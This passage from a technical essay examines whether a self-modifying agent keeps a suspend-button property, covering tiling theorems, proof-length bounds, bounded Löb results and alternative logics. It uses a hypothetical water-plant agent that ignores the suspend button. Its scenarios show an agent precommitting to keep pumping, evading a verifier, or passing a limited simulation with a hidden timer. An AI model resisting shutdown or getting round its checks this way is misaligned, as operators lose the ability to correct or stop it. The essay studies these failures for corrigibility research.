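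We can now turn any policy π into its effective policy, eff(π). We replace each self-modifying action with its counterpart and write the entries that action would have forced directly into the table. We repeat this until no self-modifying actions remain. The effective policy has the same outward behavior but never self-modifies. Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends and has only one possible result.

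The theorems also assume that the environment is fair, because no tiling theorem could hold in an environment that gave agents lower utility for staying the same. Under this assumption, called Policy Fairness, two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An agent's expected utility can depend on what it does, such as walking east, but not on the kind of processor it runs on.

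Theorem 1 states that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. The proof is short:

1. Take any self-modifying policy π. Its effective policy contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
2. The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
3. So every self-modifying policy ties with one that contains no self-modification, and none can be strictly better than all of those.

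An agent that would rather keep pumping after someone presses the suspend button gains nothing by rewriting itself tonight, because it can put "keep pumping" in its policy from the start.

The paper describes this result as unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in a single calculation, so no later agent-moment does any new thinking that an earlier one would have to trust. The theorem therefore avoids the problem that the Vingean principle describes, and no powerful agent could work out in advance what to do after every possible observation.

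### Theorem 2: assuming good coordination

UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions to later agent-moments, but an agent that expects to press red on its other try has a reason to turn itself into something more like UDT 1.1. Theorem 2 excludes such cases by assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of that policy's actions, judged separately, is at least as good as the action the agent actually takes.

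Under this assumption and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Policy Fairness implies that the agent's actual policy and its effective policy are equally good overall. Policy Coordination then implies that, at every observation, the effective policy's action is at least as good as the actual policy's, and the effective policy's action is never self-modifying.

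The agent trusts its later choices mostly because the theorem assumes that it already considers them good. Demski and colleagues themselves call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They wanted the agent to trust its choices because it understands how it makes them.

### Theorem 3: trusting a choice before making it

Theorem 3 gets closer to this aim. Suppose the agent observes o tonight and is considering a self-modifying action that will force it to take action b at a later observation o′. The theorem has five assumptions:

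- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes exactly one entry in the policy. It can't change its own entry or force a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: the self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as its harmless counterpart would be if the agent were going to take b at o′ anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: consider the best pair of actions, one for o and one for o′. The agent expects at least as much from "at o′ I will do my part of the best pair", without knowing which action that is, as from the best pair named outright.
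- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the action that looks best at o′ on its own is also part of the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions it will choose.

The proof compares a series of expected utilities, each at least as high as the one before:

1. Take the self-modifying action at o.
2. Take its counterpart at o, and b at o′. This has the same value by Fine-Grained Fairness.
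3. Take the best pair of actions, named outright. This is at least as good because it is the maximum over all pairs in which the action at o is not self-modifying.
4. Take the best such action at o, and at o′ "my part of the best pair". This is at least as good by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. Take the best such action at o, and at o′ "whatever looks best there". By Action Coordination, this is the same thing.
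6. Take the best such action at o. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that it will do whatever looks best at o′, so dropping that condition changes nothing.

The self-modifying action is therefore no better than the best action that leaves the policy alone. The agent can conclude this because it knows its decision rule, and it doesn't have to predict its particular choices, as the Vingean principle requires.

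The weak point is line 4. Suppose the water-plant agent estimates that opening valve 3 during tomorrow's flood is worth 10. If it doubts its own judgement and expects only 8 from "whatever I think best tomorrow", it will want to commit itself tonight to opening valve 3 tomorrow. Faith in Joint Argmax rules out this doubt by requiring the agent to expect at least 10 from the unnamed choice. The authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Even without foreseeing its choice, the agent must value it at least as highly as it would if it could foresee it.

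*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces this assumption with an allowance for error. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, then self-modification looks better by at most ε, so the proof doesn't increase the error. For an agent that learns from repeated rounds, the average error shrinks to zero under either of two further sets of conditions. The first requires that the action the agent chooses at o be the best one whatever it does at o′. The second drops this requirement, but the agent must keep trying every combination of actions infinitely often, in a shrinking share of rounds. If o′ is a press of the suspend button and carrying on is one of the available actions, the second set requires the agent to ignore the button infinitely often, which violates S_k.

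Limited Self-Modification is also far from true at the water plant, where a new version with better planning code would change many entries at once. Demski and colleagues expect they can weaken this assumption considerably, but not remove every limit. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never reaches a point where it has seen all the consequences. Demski and colleagues also treat self-modifications as certain to work. According to *understanding trust project update*, Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

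A computable version would need beliefs like those of a logical inductor. But UDT relies on the agent's prior, and an inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything. The authors illustrate what they would like instead with a variant of counterfactual mugging, in which the coin has an unknown bias and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega's payment depends only on what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should learn from them, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. The authors want an agent that treats the results of its own thinking this way, but they haven't yet found how to build one.

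### What has to persist along with the button

The paper's most important claim for a suspend button, made before any of the theorems, is that a desirable property does not generally tile in isolation. Any argument that a property will persist relies on other facts about the agent. If a later version loses one of those, the argument no longer holds from that version on, even if the property has survived so far. Demski and colleagues therefore study whole architectures and leave out only details such as the hardware, which just has to run the software faithfully.

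This is a reason to doubt that one narrow property would be easier to pass on than a whole goal system, though how strong a reason depends on what keeps the button in place.

The first case is an expected-utility agent with the switching utility V, which rewards normal work until someone presses the button and suspension afterwards. With the earlier figures, the agent includes suspend code in its pump software if it thinks the chance of a press is above about one in a hundred million. Suppose it builds a successor with the same utility function but a new forecasting model, which puts the chance at one in a billion. The successor leaves the code out, because that decision depends on the forecast as well as the utility function.

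As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Everitt and colleagues concluded in 2016 that self-modification is harmless if an agent judges possible futures by its current utility function. Judging futures this way gives the agent a reason to keep V, but it protects the forecasts only as far as the agent can predict what a new model will forecast.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that can change what it is able to represent, how it learns, or which edits it accepts can weaken future correction while keeping its short-term performance. For instance, a new version of the water-plant agent might use a simpler model that no longer distinguishes a button press from a faulty sensor.

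In the discussion under *from barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a reader remarked that deference and an off-switch are pointless if no humans are left to use them. The reply was that the design's penalty for irreversible impact already makes killing everyone a bad choice, even if the switch stays intact. So the design relies on a separate safety term to keep people alive to use the switch.

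The proof-based agent that uses Fallenstein's chain of theories depends on fewer things. For S_k to survive, each version must keep a working suspend routine, a verifier that accepts only valid proofs, a theory that its builder can prove consistent, and a correct account of which machines count as descendants. Everything else can change, including the planning code, the forecasts and the planner's goals. The property itself requires each version to keep a sound verifier, because the old version can't prove C(b) for a new version whose verifier accepts bad designs.

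So S_k does not tile in isolation in either design, but its narrowness helps the proof-based agent much more, because designers can list the few features that must persist in that agent. In the expected-utility agent, anything that affects a forecast or a valuation can lead it to decide against the button.

Checking only the immediate successor cannot replace this list. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives an example about usefulness instead of safety. Two systems start with the same agent and make the same first update, which passes its check and improves the expected reward by a quarter. Both then make the same second modification, which raises the reward by another quarter in one system but leaves it unchanged in the other. No later modification helps either system. No measurement at the first step could have distinguished them. Similarly, a suspend button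 that survives one rewrite could disappear at the next if nothing restricts what the successor may change.

### A level that the agent can't rewrite

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for people to work on tiling, questioned whether the agent should be able to rewrite everything. The commenter wrote that the Löbian obstacle may matter for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but that it makes the research much harder. The commenter preferred to assume that the learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level", which the agent never changes, while the AI it trains can still become very powerful. This might make it easier to argue that the AI will end up with some desirable properties.

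Demski answered that probabilistic tiling results seem strong enough and have less suspicious-looking solutions, and that the Löbian approach was no longer of interest. Demski thinks it is better to prove safety properties of the whole system than to try to prove a safety predicate for every action. This includes proving that those properties tile under reasonable assumptions and checking what happens if the assumptions are slightly wrong.

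The two then disagreed about systems whose inner workings nobody knows, among which the commenter included current deep learning. Demski doubted that anyone could rule out such a system containing agents with their own views about self-improvement, and thought the system would converge too slowly for guarantees about its final state to help. The commenter replied that a good enough guarantee would mean any such agent was too contained to improve itself, but also thought people were nowhere near competent enough to train such systems safely.

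For the suspend button, the per-action approach is better than Demski's remark suggests, because S_k is a single predicate and Fallenstein's chain gives a verifier a way to check it for every action without a fixed meta-level. But Demski's doubt about hidden agents applies to the commenter's proposal at the plant. Putting the verifier in read-only memory stops the planner from editing it, but the planner could still use a pump command, say, to get a program running on a computer that the verifier's model leaves out. Similarly, *Seeking Collaborators* says that if an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its operators are "effectively in a fight with it" and have to avoid ever giving it that chance.

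### What the agent keeps may be unsafe

The theorems establish that an agent does not prefer to change, but they don't establish that it is safe as it stands. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent at the water plant cares only about U_N, its normal work, and values pumping more than suspending. When the operators press the button, it keeps pumping. If the five assumptions hold, Theorem 3 applies to this agent in full, and its disregard for the button tiles.

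If the designers add a routine that overrides the agent's choice after a press and suspends the agent, Knowledge of Decision Procedure fails, because the action after a press no longer comes from the agent's maximization. Theorem 3 then doesn't apply, and the agent has a good reason to force "keep pumping" into its policy before anyone presses the button. The theorem can protect the button only if the agent would choose to suspend after a press anyway. Even then, it shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. If suspending and pumping have equal value, the theorem gives the agent no reason to keep the policy entry that suspends it.

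Demski and colleagues treat accepting shutdown as a separate relation, in which the AI is the trustor and the humans are the trustees. An AI that trusted the humans in this sense would not want to interfere with their decision. The three theorems don't cover this relation, because in all of them the later agent-moment shares the earlier one's prior and utility function, while the humans have their own beliefs and aims. In Theorem 3, the trust comes from knowing that the later choice will maximize the same expected utility.

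The agent would need some other reason to accept their decision, and each successor would have to keep that reason too. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski suspects that the answer lies in AIs that are uncertain about human values and also allow for humans being uncertain about them. This is still a research direction without a theorem. Demski also admits that researchers could completely solve tiling for logically uncertain agents without learning much about when humans can trust an AI.

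Demski has since turned to that last question. According to *Abram Demski*, a mentor page on the website of the research training programme MATS, Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. Demski is using one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress in AI, to study when one should trust the other.

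## Bounded proofs and weaker logics

The old version of the water-plant agent has to trust every proof that the new version might find, however long. But a real verifier has limited memory, so it can't read arbitrarily long proofs. Suppose the new version's verifier rejects any proof in T with more than n symbols. Line 4 of the six-line argument then weakens to the claim that, for every action a, if T proves C(a) in at most n symbols, then C(a) is true.

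For any particular n, T can prove this, because there are only finitely many strings of up to n symbols and the old version could check them all. Any proof of C(a) it found would itself establish C(a). But if the symbols are bits and n is 1,000, there are about 10^301 strings to check, so the old version needs a much shorter argument.

### Consistency up to a given length

Logicians have studied a closely related question about proof length. Let Con_T(n) be the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. If T is consistent, it proves Con_T(n) for each particular n, although it can't prove Con(T), which covers every n at once. According to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the shortest proof of Con_T(n) in T has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. Friedman then asked whether some fixed power of n symbols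 would also be enough, which later proved to be true.

Friedman's *Goedel's Second* (2017) gives a short argument for the lower bound. Let j be the greatest length for which T can confirm, in about n symbols, that a given proof of that length is correct. Let A be the sentence "T has no proof of A with at most j symbols".

1. Suppose T proves A in j symbols. T then proves that no such proof exists, because that is what A states. By checking the proof, T also proves that one does exist. Together these give a contradiction in about n symbols.
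2. T can carry out the reasoning in line 1 very briefly, so it has a very short proof of "if Con_T(n), then A".
3. If T could also prove Con_T(n) in clearly fewer than j symbols, it could prove A within j symbols. By line 1, T would then be inconsistent.

So a consistent T needs roughly j symbols or more. If the number of symbols needed to check a proof is the square of its length, j is about √n. Friedman's 1979 estimate was the fourth root of n, because the original argument used the checking step twice. Friedman now suspects that checking a proof of length n takes little more than n symbols, which would bring the bound close to n. Pavel Pudlák had already proved a bound of this kind in 1987. Pudlák (1998) reports in *The Lengths of Proofs* that the length is at least proportional to n/(log n)² in a system where a proof may name any object it has shown to exist.

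*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from the lower bound. If T proved Con(T), substituting any number n would give a proof of Con_T(n) in about log n symbols, the space needed to write n down. For large n, that is shorter than the bound allows.

Pudlák proved an upper bound in 1986 without checking the proofs one by one. T can define truth for formulas nested at most n levels deep, though not for all its own sentences. It can then show that its axioms of this depth are true and that its rules of inference preserve truth. It follows, one length at a time, that proofs of length up to n contain only true lines, so none of them contains the false statement 0 = 1. The whole argument is at most as long as a fixed power of n, and the result holds for PA and ZF. For suitable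 theories with a finite list of axioms, Pudlák improved the bound to a constant multiple of n.

### What a successor's proof limit costs

We can apply these logicians' bounds to the water plant, although they did not write about self-modifying agents. Pudlák's upper-bound argument shows that every line of every short proof is true, not just that no short proof ends in a contradiction, so if a short proof ends in C(a), then C(a) is true. The old version can therefore prove the weaker line 4, for all future presses of the button, with a proof whose length is at most a fixed power of n.

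It needs a non-trivial amount of computation to do this. If action a deletes the suspend code, T can quickly refute C(a), so line 4 implies that T has no proof of C(a) within n symbols. T then also has no proof of a contradiction within slightly fewer symbols, since a contradiction proves everything. A proof of line 4 is therefore about as hard to find as a proof of Con_T(n), and the lower bound applies to it.

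The old version's verifier also has a limit, and the proof that approves the new version must fit within it. The table uses invented figures to show how the limits could shrink if each version gives its successor the largest limit that its own limit allows.

| Version | Limit if line 4 costs 10n symbols | Limit if line 4 costs n² symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| 1 | 10^11 | 10^6 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 1,000 |
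| 3 | 10^9 | 31 |

If a useful safety proof takes a million symbols, the agent gets six rewrites in the middle column and one in the last. The known bounds don't settle whether limits have to shrink at all. For large n, n/(log n)² is less than n, so the bounds don't rule out a version approving a successor with the same limit as its own, but nobody has shown how to do it.

When the limit becomes too small, S_k still holds, as it did when the finite stack of theories ran out. The agent takes its fallback action, or installs a simple controller if the proof that the controller complies is short enough. The suspend routine must be able to interrupt the verifier, because otherwise the agent could miss the deadline for suspending if someone pressed the button during a long check.

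These proofs are much shorter in a stronger theory. According to Pudlák, T + Con(T) proves Con_T(n) in about log n symbols. The limits therefore need not shrink in Fallenstein's chain, where each theory proves that the next is consistent.

Length limits also allow a small step in the other direction, to a successor with a stronger theory. An agent that reasons in PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, but it can prove that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction within m symbols, if that is true. Suppose ZFC proves C(a) in n symbols, but the agent would miss the deadline after a press at step t. The proof of C(a) and a record of the failure would together give a contradiction in ZFC. If they fit within m symbols in total, PA can prove that this case doesn't occur. A failure in the distant future takes too many symbols to record, so PA can justify trust in the successor only up to some horizon.

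Such proofs may have to be very long. Krajíček and Pudlák (1989), in *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories and the Complexity of Computations*, connected their difficulty to open problems about computation. Pudlák conjectures that a theory much weaker than ZFC has no proofs of these statements whose length is a fixed power of m. Proving that conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently. However, Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, found a modest exception. PA has polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding statements for a slightly stronger theory, which consists of PA plus a weakened statement of PA's consistency.

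### Löb's theorem with a length limit

One might hope that a limit on proof length would also make the strange consequences of Löb's theorem disappear. Critch (2016) proved that it doesn't. Write □_m φ for "T proves φ in at most m symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. The Parametric Bounded Löb theorem concerns a single proof in T of

for every k above some number, □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k).

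T also proves p(k) for every k above some possibly larger number, provided the limit f(k) grows faster than a threshold that depends on log k and on how much work it takes T to check a proof.

The proof follows Löb's, with a count of the symbols that each of the three provability conditions adds. The logarithm appears because a single general argument in T covers all k. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing that number, which takes about log k symbols. Once k is large enough, the whole argument fits within f(k).

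This is compatible with the old version proving line 4 for a fixed n. That proof gets longer as n grows, so it isn't a single proof that covers every n. If the old version had a single proof of line 4 for every n, T would prove that deleting the suspend code is safe.

Critch mainly applies the result to FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots that search only proofs of up to k symbols still cooperate if k is large enough. In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness". The published version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019), presents the result as applying to theorem provers and software that verifies programs.

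For successors, the effect can be harmful. Slepnev's rejected rule accepted Y on a proof of "if X wins, then Y wins", and so it accepted every program. Suppose X searches only proofs of up to k symbols. Let p(k) be "X accepts Y", where Y ignores the suspend button. Adding a few symbols to a short proof of p(k) still produces the proof X is looking for, so the condition of Critch's theorem holds. If k is large enough, X accepts Y. Critch does not discuss this rule, but the theorem shows that limiting the search won't repair it.

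### Trust over a limited horizon

In their 2026 paper on introspection in language models, Zhang and colleagues limit how far ahead an agent looks instead of how long its proofs are. They construct a program that simulates its own code for at most H steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified program. The limit ensures the evaluation always finishes. They say their construction needs only "approximate successor trust" over the same H steps. They don't specify how good the approximation must be, or how errors would accumulate over many generations.

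If the water-plant agent tests successors by simulating them for H steps, a successor with a timer that deletes the suspend code at step H + 1 will pass. Designers could require every version to suspend itself by step H unless the operators renew it, and the simulation could check this. But each run covers only one sequence of button presses and sensor readings. Simulating a better planner in full also conflicts with the Vingean principle.

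The paper also argues that no safety rule written into such a program's source code is structurally protected, because some sequence of modifications can rewrite any part of the code, including the part that evaluates modifications. Zhang and colleagues therefore want safety rules enforced from outside, by something the program can't change. However, their proof lets the program use an evaluator that accepts every change, so it shows only that the code can change in these ways. It doesn't show that an agent which requires a proof of S_k would ever approve such a change. When they make the evaluator require proofs, their program becomes equivalent to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, so it faces the same Löbian obstacle.

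### Arithmetic without multiplication

An agent could instead reason in a theory too weak for Löb's proof to work. The logician Dan Willard built theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. He surveys and extends them in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011). These theories treat subtraction and division as basic operations, and they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. One kind can still prove that every two numbers have a sum, and it proves its own consistency for a restricted type of proof that uses no lemmas. Another kind can't prove this about sums, but it proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs.

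Multiplication matters because joining two proofs roughly multiplies the numbers that code them. For example, writing a five-digit number after a six-digit one gives an eleven-digit number, which is about the size of their product. A theory that can't prove that products always exist can't prove that joined proofs always exist either. This blocks D2, the condition that lets T combine a proof of A → B with a proof of A. D3 fails too, since it needs even larger numbers.

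This limits the agent's everyday reasoning, because it loses general arguments that rely on products and powers, which are common in planning and program analysis. Giving up lemmas can also lengthen a proof by more than any fixed number of repeated exponentials, as Pudlák explains.

Such an agent could often still verify S_k for a fixed controller, because Willard's theories can include the Π1 theorems of PA, and "this controller always suspends on time" may be one of them. If the successor makes its own decisions by proof, however, the old version needs line 4. Earlier, it inferred line 4 from consistency, since a proof of C(a) and a proof that C(a) fails would together give a contradiction. This inference can't generally be made in a theory without D2, so the agent's knowledge that its theory is consistent doesn't give it the trust that consistency gave in Fallenstein's chain.

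### Proofs that make a claim assertible

Weaver, who suggested limiting a successor to proving theorems, also proposed a way to let it act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* adds the notion of assertibility to arithmetic. A sentence A is assertible, written J(A), if it has a perfect rational justification. The axioms include A → J(A) but not J(A) → A, because accepting J(A) → A would mean endorsing every justification in advance, including any that relied on J(A) → A itself.

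Weaver extends a theory S that includes PA to a theory that proves every one of its theorems assertible. Löb's proof fails at line 8, which needs "if φ is provable, then φ". The extended theory proves only "if φ is provable, then J(φ)", where J(φ) means that φ is assertible. It also can't use the law of excluded middle, the principle that either A or not-A holds, for statements about assertibility. The theory refutes the sentence L, "L is not assertible", so it proves J(not-L). If it could also assume that L is either assertible or not, it would prove J(0 = 1).

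To make this useful, Weaver adds a rule that a proof of J(A) permits any action that a proof of A would permit. The water-plant agent could then act on an assistant's report that T proves C(a), without seeing the proof. It could also act if it showed that each record of button presses has its own proof of compliance, even without a single proof covering all of them. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent theory that includes PA always allows a direct inference from the existence of these separate proofs to compliance for every record.

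A successor that acts for itself needs more. Weaver introduces unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each one greater than the next. Agent i may act only if it proves that the action makes its goal assertible κ_i times over, which we can write as J^{κ_i}(goal). With S_k as the goal, agent 1 can approve agent 2 as follows:

1. Agent 2 will act only on a proof that its action leads to J^{κ₂}(S_k).
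2. Whatever agent 2 proves is assertible, so J(J^{κ₂}(S_k)) holds.
3. Since κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, this is J^{κ₁}(S_k), which is what agent 1 needs.

No sequence of ordinary whole numbers can decrease forever, but any proof uses only finitely many of the equations between the κs, and large enough numbers satisfy those equations. Weaver accepts that the method is somewhat nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as usually stated, has a standard solution.

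So the agent can verify S_k for a successor in a weakened sense. It proves that S_k is assertible many times over, but not that S_k is true, so its operators have to infer the truth of S_k themselves. Weaver proves that if S is sound, the enlarged theory never makes a false arithmetical statement assertible, even when assertibility is repeated any fixed number of times. The argument about successors assumes that this result still holds once the theory includes the κs.

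Consistency is not enough for this method, even though S_k has a deadline. Let S be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The enlarged theory is consistent, but it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Under Weaver's rule about action, an agent using this theory could justify removing the suspend code.

### Knowledge without introspection

Philosophers and game theorists use logics to describe what agents know and believe. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that most standard ones fail for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. Here □φ means "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ". D1 and D2 are standard rules in these logics, and D3 becomes positive introspection: if the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.

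The usual logic of knowledge also has the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every sentence, including false ones. The usual logic of belief assumes instead that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this assumption too, so by Löb's theorem it also believes a contradiction. A defender could exclude self-referential sentences, but Ahrenbach replies that these logics often include them already. In game theory, for example, a fact p is common knowledge if the sentence "p is true and everybody knows this sentence" is true.

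Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid the problem. Since self-reference, D1 and D2 count as fixed features of such agents, positive introspection is the natural condition to weaken. An agent without it could know that a new pump controller is safe without knowing that it knows this. It would be less able to plan around its own knowledge, though people are often unaware of what they know too.

Giving up D3 would not let the water-plant agent trust everything its own theory proves. Suppose T proves □φ → φ for every φ, and let G be the sentence "G is not provable". If G were provable, it would be true, and so not provable. Hence G is not provable, which is what G states. We have proved G, so by D1 it is provable, which is a contradiction. This argument, a version of the knower paradox, uses only D1 and self-reference.

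Without D3, a consistent theory might still prove its own consistency. But the old version can't establish line 4 for S_k from consistency alone. It also needs to prove that whenever an action breaks the deadline, T can prove that it does. For example, suppose a device ignores a press at step p if p codes a proof of φ. Installing it breaks S_k exactly when φ is provable. If the old version could prove that T proves every such failure, it could also prove that whenever φ is provable, T can prove that φ is provable. This is D3, so Löb's theorem would apply again.
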